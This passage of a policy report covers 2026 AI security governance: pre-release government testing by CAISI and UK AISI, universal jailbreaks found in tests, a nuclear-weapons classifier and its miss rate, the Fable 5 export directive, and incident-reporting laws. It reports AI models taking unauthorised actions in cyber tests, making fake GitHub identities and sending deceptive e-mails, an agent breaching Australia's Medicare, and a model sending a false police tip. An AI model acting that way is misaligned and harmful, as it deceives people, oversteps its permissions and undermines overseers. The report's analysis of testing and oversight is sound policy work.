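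Supporters have tried to bypass him by adding a renewal until 2035 to the annual defence bill. The House has passed the bill with the renewal included, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep it (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). But the Senate failed to open debate on its own version of the bill in July. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after the November elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers. Another short extension may be the most likely result, and it would leave companies planning a few months at a time.

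### ANCHOR-CI and the dispute over liability

The act covers technical information better than it covers discussions between companies and officials. For example, a power company may want to tell officials how long a city could manage without a particular substation, but that information is neither a threat indicator nor a defensive measure.

From 2006, companies could discuss vulnerabilities with the government in the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. The Department of Homeland Security exempted the council from the federal law that normally opens advisory groups' meetings and papers to the public, so companies could describe weak points without attackers or rivals reading the minutes. The department abolished the council in March 2025, which left companies unsure what they could safely say in joint meetings. Its replacement is called ANCHOR-CI.

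Companies and officials have disagreed over how far the new council should protect its members from liability. Closing a meeting to the public doesn't necessarily stop a regulator or a plaintiff from using an admission a company made there. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO that similar doubts could discourage companies from reporting flaws to Gold Eagle, especially ones that nobody has fixed yet. He pointed to SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its security chief in 2023 over what they had told investors, and dropped the case two years later.

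Giving companies complete immunity when they report a vulnerability would protect negligent companies too. A narrower rule could bar regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself, but let them prove the same facts from other evidence. This would remove a reason for honest companies to stay silent while giving careless ones little protection.

### Would this system work for AI developers?

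AI developers already take part in this system when their models find flaws in other companies' software. They can join easily because a report on a flaw names a product, a version and the steps that reproduce the problem, and doesn't have to mention any customer. The recipient can check the report by running those steps, but has no such way to check a report of a worrying conversation.

The same approach could handle many weaknesses in the models themselves. Like a software vulnerability, a jailbreak is specific, and another person can test it. It is harder to fix, however, because a slightly different wording may work after the developer has blocked the first one. The same jailbreak may also work on other developers' models, so a coordinator would have to warn several developers at once, as CERT/CC does when many products share the same code. The developer of an open-weight model cannot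 fix copies that people have already downloaded.

CERT/CC would be a better hub for such reports than a police force or a regulator, since it cannot punish the companies that report to it. But it specialises in software. A report of a jailbreak that produces dangerous biological information would need to go to a smaller group that includes people who can judge the biology and have clearance to discuss it.

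Legal protection is less certain, because the 2015 act covers ways of defeating a "security control", a term that may or may not include a filter on questions about pathogens. Congress could settle this in the defence bill, which would already add a definition of AI to the act. The act plainly does not let a developer hand over a customer's conversations on the ground that they sound like a biological plot. It lets the government use properly shared information to prevent an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, but a company must first have a legal basis for sharing it.

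Fixing a reported flaw is up to the product's maker, which can start the same day without a warrant or an arrest. In the United States, no general law requires it to act. The pressure comes mostly from the finder, who sets a deadline after which customers will learn about the flaw even if there is no patch. A biological jailbreak would need a different kind of deadline, because publishing the jailbreak could help an attacker. If the developer missed the date, the coordinator could tell CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, and publish only the developer's name and the length of the delay.

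## Government testing of AI models before release

CAISI and UK AISI can both look for jailbreaks and other weaknesses before the public gets a model, while the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or postpone the release.

A good test needs both the government and the developer. The developer has the model and can switch off its safeguards to see what it would otherwise refuse to do. But the developer's staff may not recognise a dangerous answer. Much of the information about designing nuclear weapons is secret by law, so an employee without a security clearance can't tell whether the model's answer is correct. Intelligence agencies may also know which methods real groups have tried and where they got stuck. An answer that solves one of those problems is more worrying than one that repeats textbook material.

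Officials could test a model without the developer's help once it is released, but by then someone planning an attack could be using it too. The public version also refuses many questions, which hides what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.

### From access to release

Government testing starts with an agreement on who may use the model and how they must protect it. CAISI's agreements allow testing before and after release, including in classified settings, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often give testers a version with some or all safeguards removed.

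Testers use that version to find out what the model could do for an attacker who had defeated the safeguards. They ask it expert questions or let it attack a simulated network. They then use the finished version to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. But finding one had become harder. For biological misuse, it took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Seven hours of work won't stop a determined group, but a long series of attempts gives the developer more chances to detect the group through monitoring.

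Government testers report their findings privately to the developer. In September 2025, OpenAI described two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's biological safeguards. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak. These examples show government testers finding weaknesses that companies had missed. However, the companies chose which examples to publish, and the number of weaknesses that both sides missed is unknown.

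The developer then decides whether to release the model, restrict it to approved customers or do more work on it. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a release, and a completed test does not certify that a model is safe.

### CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

The Biden administration set up CAISI within the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration gave the institute its present focus on standards and national security. By October 2026 the government had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's preferred term for AI.

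OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US government in 2024 and renegotiated them in 2026. Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements that May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. CAISI looks at risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.

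CAISI cannot employ experts on every weapon, so it borrows them from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it has chaired since November 2024. MeriTalk reported at the time that the founding members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The FBI was not on the list, although its agents have the most experience of how American plotters behave.

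TRAINS still had a role in testing in May 2026, when the new agreements allowed its experts to take part. There is little public evidence of what it has done since, and the government has apparently not published a list of its current members or of the models the taskforce has tested. The taskforce may be doing classified work, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is active.

White House officials were worried about the Anthropic ties of CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, and he was forced out after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, left within months. By November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An online summary of the same Associated Press story, HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, gives CAISI's annual budget as $10 million,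 well below that of its British counterpart.

PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) says that a White House office recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Reporting directly to the White House could get an urgent finding to someone able to act on it, but it could also let political advisers soften a result that embarrassed a favoured company. Publishing the results would be one protection against this, because outside researchers could check them.

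### The British institute

The British government created UK AISI's predecessor, a taskforce, in 2023 with an initial £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. Developers cooperate partly because its staff find problems the developers want to fix, and partly because several promised access at a summit the UK hosted in 2023.

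UK AISI can also test safeguards while the developer is still building them. For OpenAI's products, it examined prototypes of the biological safeguards and non-public details. This access makes the tests harder to pass because the testers don't have to guess how the defence works, as an outside attacker would.

Testing a model can itself cause harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that in July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's cyber tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive e-mails to people who maintained real software. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, which makes a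 test more realistic but also makes mistakes more dangerous. The institute is now building new network controls and live monitoring.

In October, CISA, the NSA and the standards institute published voluntary practices that address only accidents in which a model does something nobody instructed it to do. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they recommend routing a model's internet traffic through a monitored gateway and assuming that the model will find any gap. The practices would not cover an attack ordered by a criminal.

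### The nuclear filter

The best public example of turning secret expertise into a working safeguard comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear weapons. It began testing Anthropic's models in a secure environment in 2024. It then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The list could safely be shared with staff who had no security clearance, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

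The agency and Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of invented conversations to avoid sharing the agency's secrets or Anthropic's user chats. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was about 96%.

These figures are good but preliminary. The filter missed about one harmful conversation in twenty, and a plotter whose writing style evaded it once might evade it every time. The test produced no false alarms, but even if it had included 300 harmless conversations, that result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. When Anthropic used the filter on real traffic, it flagged some innocent discussions of news from the Middle East. A second program that examined several flagged conversations together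 correctly classified these as harmless.

A biological version would be harder to build. One agency holds most of the American government's knowledge of nuclear weapons, and few people have an innocent reason to ask for design details. Knowledge of pathogens is spread across universities, companies and several departments, and thousands of researchers ask legitimate questions that resemble an attacker's. But the same division of labour would still work, with officials who have access to intelligence supplying the warning signs and the developer applying them without sending its users' conversations to the government.

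### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Section 3 of the June 2026 order that led to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse set up a second route for testing. The text published by the White House gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". It also required them to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the standards institute.

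Developers of covered models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of important systems, much as Project Glasswing's members did. The order also bars using this section to require a licence or any other permission to release a model.

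Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the agency must run its benchmark whether or not they volunteer. That is true of models the NSA can buy or download, but before release the agency still needs the developer to provide the model.

The agencies had until 1 August. An official told The Next Web that they had finished on time, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan reports that those present agreed to it, but no official list of participants appears to be public. The framework itself was still secret as of 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

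The known details come from people who attended. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but not open-weight models. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". Officials from several agencies review each model, which the government keeps in a high-security environment with a detailed log of who uses it. They want versions as close to release as possible.

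Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to do badly on questions it had seen and an attacker could learn what worries the NSA. These reasons don't apply to the rules on who must be invited, how long a review takes or how a company can dispute a result. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Smaller developers told Nolan they fear customers will prefer models the government seems to have approved.

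### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department took separate action to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a letter, it told the company to deny access to all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected users. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

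The two sides disagree about why this was necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's case as David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, described it. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown it could get past Fable's safeguards, and that this could make a cyberweapon usable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

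Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the jailbreak to amount to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The statement adds that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

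Outsiders cannot settle this from what either side has published. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, and Sacks was defending the administration's decision. But a neutral laboratory could easily have tested part of the dispute by trying the same task on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reporting within days whether Fable gave an attacker anything GPT-5.5 did not.

The government had a chance to test the model. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers for thousands of hours before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. However, nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a narrower jailbreak had to be to justify a recall.

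### Was the order legal?

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The Commerce Department can also send a company a private letter requiring a licence with immediate effect. It had used such letters mainly to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, and on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that both fit poorly. The letter applied to foreigners from every country and didn't identify a military use. In addition, a customer who types a question receives an answer, not the model, and the department had previously treated similar cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

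Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal theory was at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. But he pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it already. Another company sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled, so the legal question remains open.

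The restrictions ended in stages. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It removed the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to CyberScoop, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" was an odd word to use, because the administration had just disclaimed any power to license models.

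Critics mostly accepted that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, but objected to how the government did it here. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim's complaint that the order was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that private, one-off directives leave the industry and the public ignorant of the threat. Such directives also invite suspicion, in this case because the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to allow certain military uses, and because officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from its rivals.

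The effects reached other companies all the same. OpenAI limited the release of a new model of its own, according to Fortune (2026).

The export rules were also poorly suited to stopping a small domestic group. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American planning an attack could have kept using Fable 5, and a Canadian engineer repairing a hospital's network in Ohio would have lost access.

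Anthropic has since promised to give the government its frontier models before release and to form teams that work on officials' concerns. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Such a scale would help in the next dispute if the government agrees in advance what response each score justifies.

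### Should testing be compulsory?

| Arrangement | Main risks it covers | Can the developer refuse? | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Cyber, biological, chemical | Yes | None |
| UK AISI tests | Cyber, biological, chemical, loss of control | Yes | None |
| Framework under Order 14409 | Cyber | Yes | None |
| Commerce letter of June 2026 | Cyber | No | Barred all foreign users |

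Voluntary testing is quick to arrange, and a developer that trusts the testers may show them more than a law would require. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* suggests that taking part may also build a company's credibility with national security agencies. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline testing or release the model before the test is finished, and those are the cases that matter most. The June episode also shows that a government without clear legal powers may still intervene, using a law written for another purpose.

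Anthropic argues that the government should be able to block an unsafe release under a fair and transparent process set by statute. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, fears that the current secrecy is already creating a de facto licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge. They want different amounts of regulation, but all three object to officials deciding in secret.

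Congress could require developers to submit their most capable models to the government for a fixed testing period before release. Developers would not need approval, and could release the models after that period unless officials persuaded a judge that a specific, documented danger justified a delay. This would protect companies from a slow or vindictive agency, because the government would lose its chance to object if it missed the deadline. The European Union's AI Act already imposes a weaker requirement. It lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but does not require a test before release.

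Any such law would need more testers than CAISI can pay for on $10 million a year. With too few testers, the tests would be superficial or models would have to wait. The new Congress may be willing to act, since an exit poll found that more than half of voters in November gave a lot of weight to AI and data centres. However, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders, protecting their own jurisdiction, are already resisting a special AI panel.

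### The gap in biology

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The same few models tend to lead in both cyber and biology, so a model that is dangerous in biology will often qualify for review because of its hacking skills. But the review itself may not cover biology. Section 3 does not name a role for the Health Department or the Energy Department, whose staff know the most about pathogens and run the laboratories that study them.

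There is some justification for starting with cyber. Criminals are already using AI to break into networks, and a tester can run a model against a simulated network and get a result within hours. Testing whether a model helps a beginner do laboratory work takes people, equipment and time. The participants in the 2025 trial worked for eight weeks, so a 30-day review is too short to repeat it. The 90 days in the earlier draft would have covered the laboratory work but not the months of analysis that followed.

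CAISI's agreements cover biology and have no such deadline, so they are better suited to this work. Testers could start a laboratory trial on an early version of a model, then use the final 30 days to check how much the finished version had improved on written and computer-based tasks. The framework favors testing nearly finished models, which makes sense for cyber but would start a biological trial too late.

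## Sharing threats and incidents among AI developers

Government testers examine one model at a time, but several developers' models may have the same weakness. A user who fails to get help from one chatbot can also quickly try another. Developers can help by warning one another and the government. In the United States they mostly do this voluntarily, and in late 2026 the federal government was still deciding what it wanted them to report.

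### What developers could share

A misuse pattern is a way people try to use a model for harm, for example by asking about a disease and then about how to get past a DNA supplier's checks. A safeguard weakness is a way around a model's protections, such as a jailbreak. A dangerous capability is a harmful task that a new model turns out to be able to do, even if nobody has misused it yet.

| Information | Who needs it | Main obstacles |
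|---|---|---|
| Misuse pattern | Other developers, the FBI | Privacy law; intelligence about real groups is often secret |
| Safeguard weakness | Developers whose models may share it, CAISI | A leak would help attackers; embarrassment |
| Dangerous capability | Whoever defends the likely target, such as software makers or DNA suppliers | Trade secrets; competition and export law |

Suppose a plotter has 40 questions, and each developer's software flags an account after 20 such questions in a month. If he divides them evenly among four developers' chatbots, each developer sees ten and none flags his account. A developer that had seen the sequence before could describe it to the others, and they could lower their thresholds for it. They still wouldn't know that the four accounts belonged to one man unless they also compared account details, which is more intrusive. A description that quotes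 no customer is the easiest information to share under the Stored Communications Act.

Competition law mostly affects the sharing of information about capabilities. American law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit competition. Warning rivals about a jailbreak does not limit competition, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. But a developer that describes what an unreleased model can do also tells its rivals about a future product. If the companies then agree to delay their releases, a court might treat them as a cartel.

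Export and secrecy rules also limit what can be shared. Under the export rules described earlier, explaining weapon-related details to a foreign engineer at another company could require a licence. Secrecy rules may also prevent a government expert from telling a developer why a model's answer is dangerous.

Companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputations. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warned that these worries could keep companies from sharing information about vulnerabilities and their models' behaviour with Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.

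### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry set up in 2023, runs the main information exchange between AI developers. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all six signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances unique to frontier AI.

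The "threats" category may be too narrow to cover everything in the table above. The Frontier Model Forum's slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* define threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. That clearly covers an attempt to steal a model, but it may not cover a man who asks a chatbot about a pathogen and accepts its refusals. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* describes the purpose of sharing more broadly and includes biological, chemical and nuclear threats, so members may in practice share more than the definition suggests.

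The Forum has said little about how much its members use the exchange. Its executive director called the exchange a success in testimony to a House subcommittee, but gave neither the number of warnings nor an example of an attack that one had stopped (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Keeping the details secret is sensible, because a description of a working jailbreak would help attackers, but the Forum could publish the number of warnings and how many led a member to change its safeguards without revealing those details.

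The agreement also has limited membership. The six members Meserole listed in June did not include SpaceX, Nvidia or any Chinese developer, although SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September 2026. The agreement also connects companies with one another, not with the police. Meserole told the subcommittee that many developers have separate voluntary channels to the government, including one with CAISI.

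He argued that strengthening these channels would be faster than creating new institutions, and that they should carry a few important warnings rather than large amounts of technical data. He also said that companies need clear guidance on competition and export law, and on whether the public could obtain what they tell the government. His case for existing channels is plausible, although he runs one of them.

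Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments, which included sharing information about risks, and gave them about half the available marks on average. They relied on public evidence, so a company that warned its rivals in confidence could get no credit. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria and gave none more than 35%. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also grades companies on information sharing, largely from what they publish. These scores show how open a company is with the public, but they are weak evidence of whether a warning about a jailbreak reached a competitor in time.

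### A new ISAC or the existing ones

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, an information sharing and analysis center for AI security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector such as banking. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

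Seven months later, the plan for an AI information-sharing center was still a draft. Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at CISA, told reporters in February 2026 that a "pre-decisional memo" was circulating within the government and that he knew of no launch date (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*). He did not want the center to duplicate private schemes, and he worried that if the government designed it badly, the industry would later build a parallel group of its own.

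IT-ISAC, the ISAC for information technology companies, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that a new centre is unnecessary. It reasons that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing, another such tool, has no ISAC of its own. Existing ISACs already discuss AI threats and know their own sectors, and the government can send them intelligence today. IT-ISAC has a stake in the question because it would lose some of its role to a new centre.

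Its argument is strong for attacks that use AI against a bank or a hospital. A bank's ISAC can warn other banks about malicious code whether a person or a model wrote it. But a bank cannot fix a jailbreak, and most ISAC members have no use for a warning that an unreleased model can design a toxin. Those warnings need to go to AI developers and biologists. The government could therefore leave attacks on companies to the existing ISACs and give an AI-ISAC the narrower job of handling weaknesses in models, which the Forum now does for only six firms. Either way, the Action Plan's proposal was about AI security, so reports of biological plots would still need another channel.

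### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body in which government and AI companies would exchange classified information. It would give priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The government would tell company staff with security clearances how real groups have tried to get and use dangerous weapons, and the companies would use this to design filters and tests. In return, Hersman wants companies to report suspicious behaviour quickly and consistently, after removing details that the government does not need. Analysts could then compare reports from several developers against secret intelligence.

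In the invented plot, the AI developer could describe the brother's conversations to the centre without naming him. If an analyst knew that a foreign group was trying the same method, she could ask the developer to look again. But the brother had no foreign contacts, so intelligence files would contain nothing about him, and analysts could not match an anonymous description to the name on a DNA order. The centre would need FBI staff and a lawful procedure for asking who the user is. Hersman calls for strong protections for civil liberties, which would matter most when the centre asks for a user's identity.

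A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships for sharing threat intelligence with AI companies. Hersman thought the centre could be part of the agencies' response, but criticised the White House's approach for focusing on cyber threats and depending on temporary arrangements. She wanted the centre to work alongside CAISI, the Forum and the ISACs.

The main argument against a classified channel is its cost. Each company would need cleared employees and secure rooms, which small developers could hardly afford. Many AI researchers are also foreigners who cannot easily get an American clearance. A cheaper first step, modeled on the nuclear filter described earlier, would be a list of warning signs that staff without a clearance can use. A classified channel would be most useful where the warning signs change quickly or would themselves help an attacker.

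### Warning of dangerous capabilities

A developer may discover a dangerous capability months before any outsider can use it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for using that time, loosely modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

A developer, government tester or independent researcher who finds the capability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would check the report and pass it to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies that can act on it. Each kind of risk would have a lead agency, so that a report about pathogens, for example, would not be delayed while departments argued over who was responsible for it.

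Nobody can patch a model's skill at virology the way a software maker patches a flaw, so defenders have to strengthen protections outside the model. In one of the paper's two hypothetical cases, a developer finds before release that its model is unusually good at breaking into computers, and works with the government to use it to protect critical infrastructure first. In the other, somebody improves a freely available biological design tool until it gives real help with designing pathogens. Because the tool is already public, governments track its progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

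Events similar to both cases have since occurred. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and the researchers who disguised dangerous protein sequences warned the makers of screening software before publishing. Each time, those who found the problem decided whom to warn. A coordinator would be most useful to the people they did not think of, such as a small water company or a DNA supplier abroad.

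Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. A vague duty can lead companies to report too much if they fear punishment for silence, or too little if they are unsure that the law protects what they send. The proposal built on reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked. Congress has not replaced them, and no US federal law requires developers to tell the government about dangerous capabilities or safety incidents, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

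### State and European incident laws

The European Union and two US states have laws requiring reports of some incidents. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm from a model; theft of or tampering with a model, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for imminent danger |
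| New York, RAISE Act | Closely follows California's | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU, AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

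These triggers make the laws more useful for investigating a disaster than for preventing one. California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the three laws would require a developer to report a plotter whom its chatbot refused to help, or a new jailbreak that nobody had yet used to hurt anyone. The European duty covers smaller harms, but it also generally applies only after harm has occurred.

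California requires large developers to send its emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries could give early warning of a dangerous capability before a model is released, if the office has someone who can understand them. The law also exempts them from public records requests, which removes one reason for developers to write them vaguely.

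Hoefer cites research from GovAI, an AI governance think tank, that recommends extending reporting rules to near-misses and encouraging companies to report early and frankly. Near-misses are much more common than disasters, so they show sooner which safeguards keep failing.

### The planned federal warning system

Since October 2026, Emil Michael's committee in the Super Intelligence Force has been designing a federal system for such reports. NDTV reports that the White House described it as "early warnings and systemized notifications" from AI laboratories. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says that by 12 November Michael was reporting progress on national standards for developers. But by early December the government had apparently not published a reporting form, a deadline or a list of recipients.

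The voluntary practices for accidents mentioned earlier are the closest thing to a finished model. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) calls such an accident a "control incident" and uses "near-miss" for an event that could foreseeably have become one. Michael's system is supposed to cover jailbreaks and hacks too, which makes it more relevant to attacks by small groups.

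Under these practices, a developer first makes any report the law requires, for example to CISA or the police. It then sends CAISI and the NSA an account of what the agent did without permission and why, according to National Law Review. CAISI is short of money and has no permanent leader, so it may struggle to use many such accounts.

Michael also has to decide how serious a jailbreak must be before a company reports it. Even well-protected models have jailbreaks, and users discover minor ones all the time. If developers report them all, officials will miss the few that matter. NIST, NSA and CISA want companies to score the severity of control incidents, but leave a common scale for future work.

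Legal risk discourages developers from writing detailed incident reports, because a frank account of what failed and when engineers knew can help people suing the developer as well as other companies. National Law Review advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, so that they can keep the findings out of court. This may delay what the government learns or leave it with less detail.

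In November the Force discussed relief from liability, but accounts differ on who would get it. Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the aim was to encourage AI companies to disclose serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack overwhelms. If Geller is right, a bank that suffered an attack would benefit, but the developer whose model carried it out would still have good reason to disclose little.

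### Eighty-four days

An accident in Australia shows how slow reporting can be. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. California allows 15 days for reporting, but the comparison is rough because the state counts from discovery, not from the event, and the breach would probably not have triggered its law unless somebody was injured or the agent deceived OpenAI.

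The effect of a reporting deadline depends heavily on when it starts. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. Most of that delay came before anyone at the company knew about the tip, so even a strict deadline starting at discovery would have shortened it very little. Better monitoring would have helped more. A law could also require developers to report both when an incident happened and when staff found it, which would show which companies detect problems slowly.

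These cases may not be typical, but CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Accidents should be among the easier incidents to reconstruct, because the developer has its own records of what the agent did, whereas a plotter would be trying to hide. The beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial worked for eight weeks, so a warning that took 84 days would arrive after such a project had ended.

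### Aviation's confidential reports

Airlines had a similar problem in 1974. A United crew misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the collection of reports. Its staff remove names before sharing lessons from the reports, and they warn the FAA and the airlines of urgent hazards. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

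The scheme worked because reporters trusted the recipient, gained something from reporting and could see the results in published warnings. The reports are very good at revealing dangers, but they cannot show how common a danger is, because pilots choose whether to send them.

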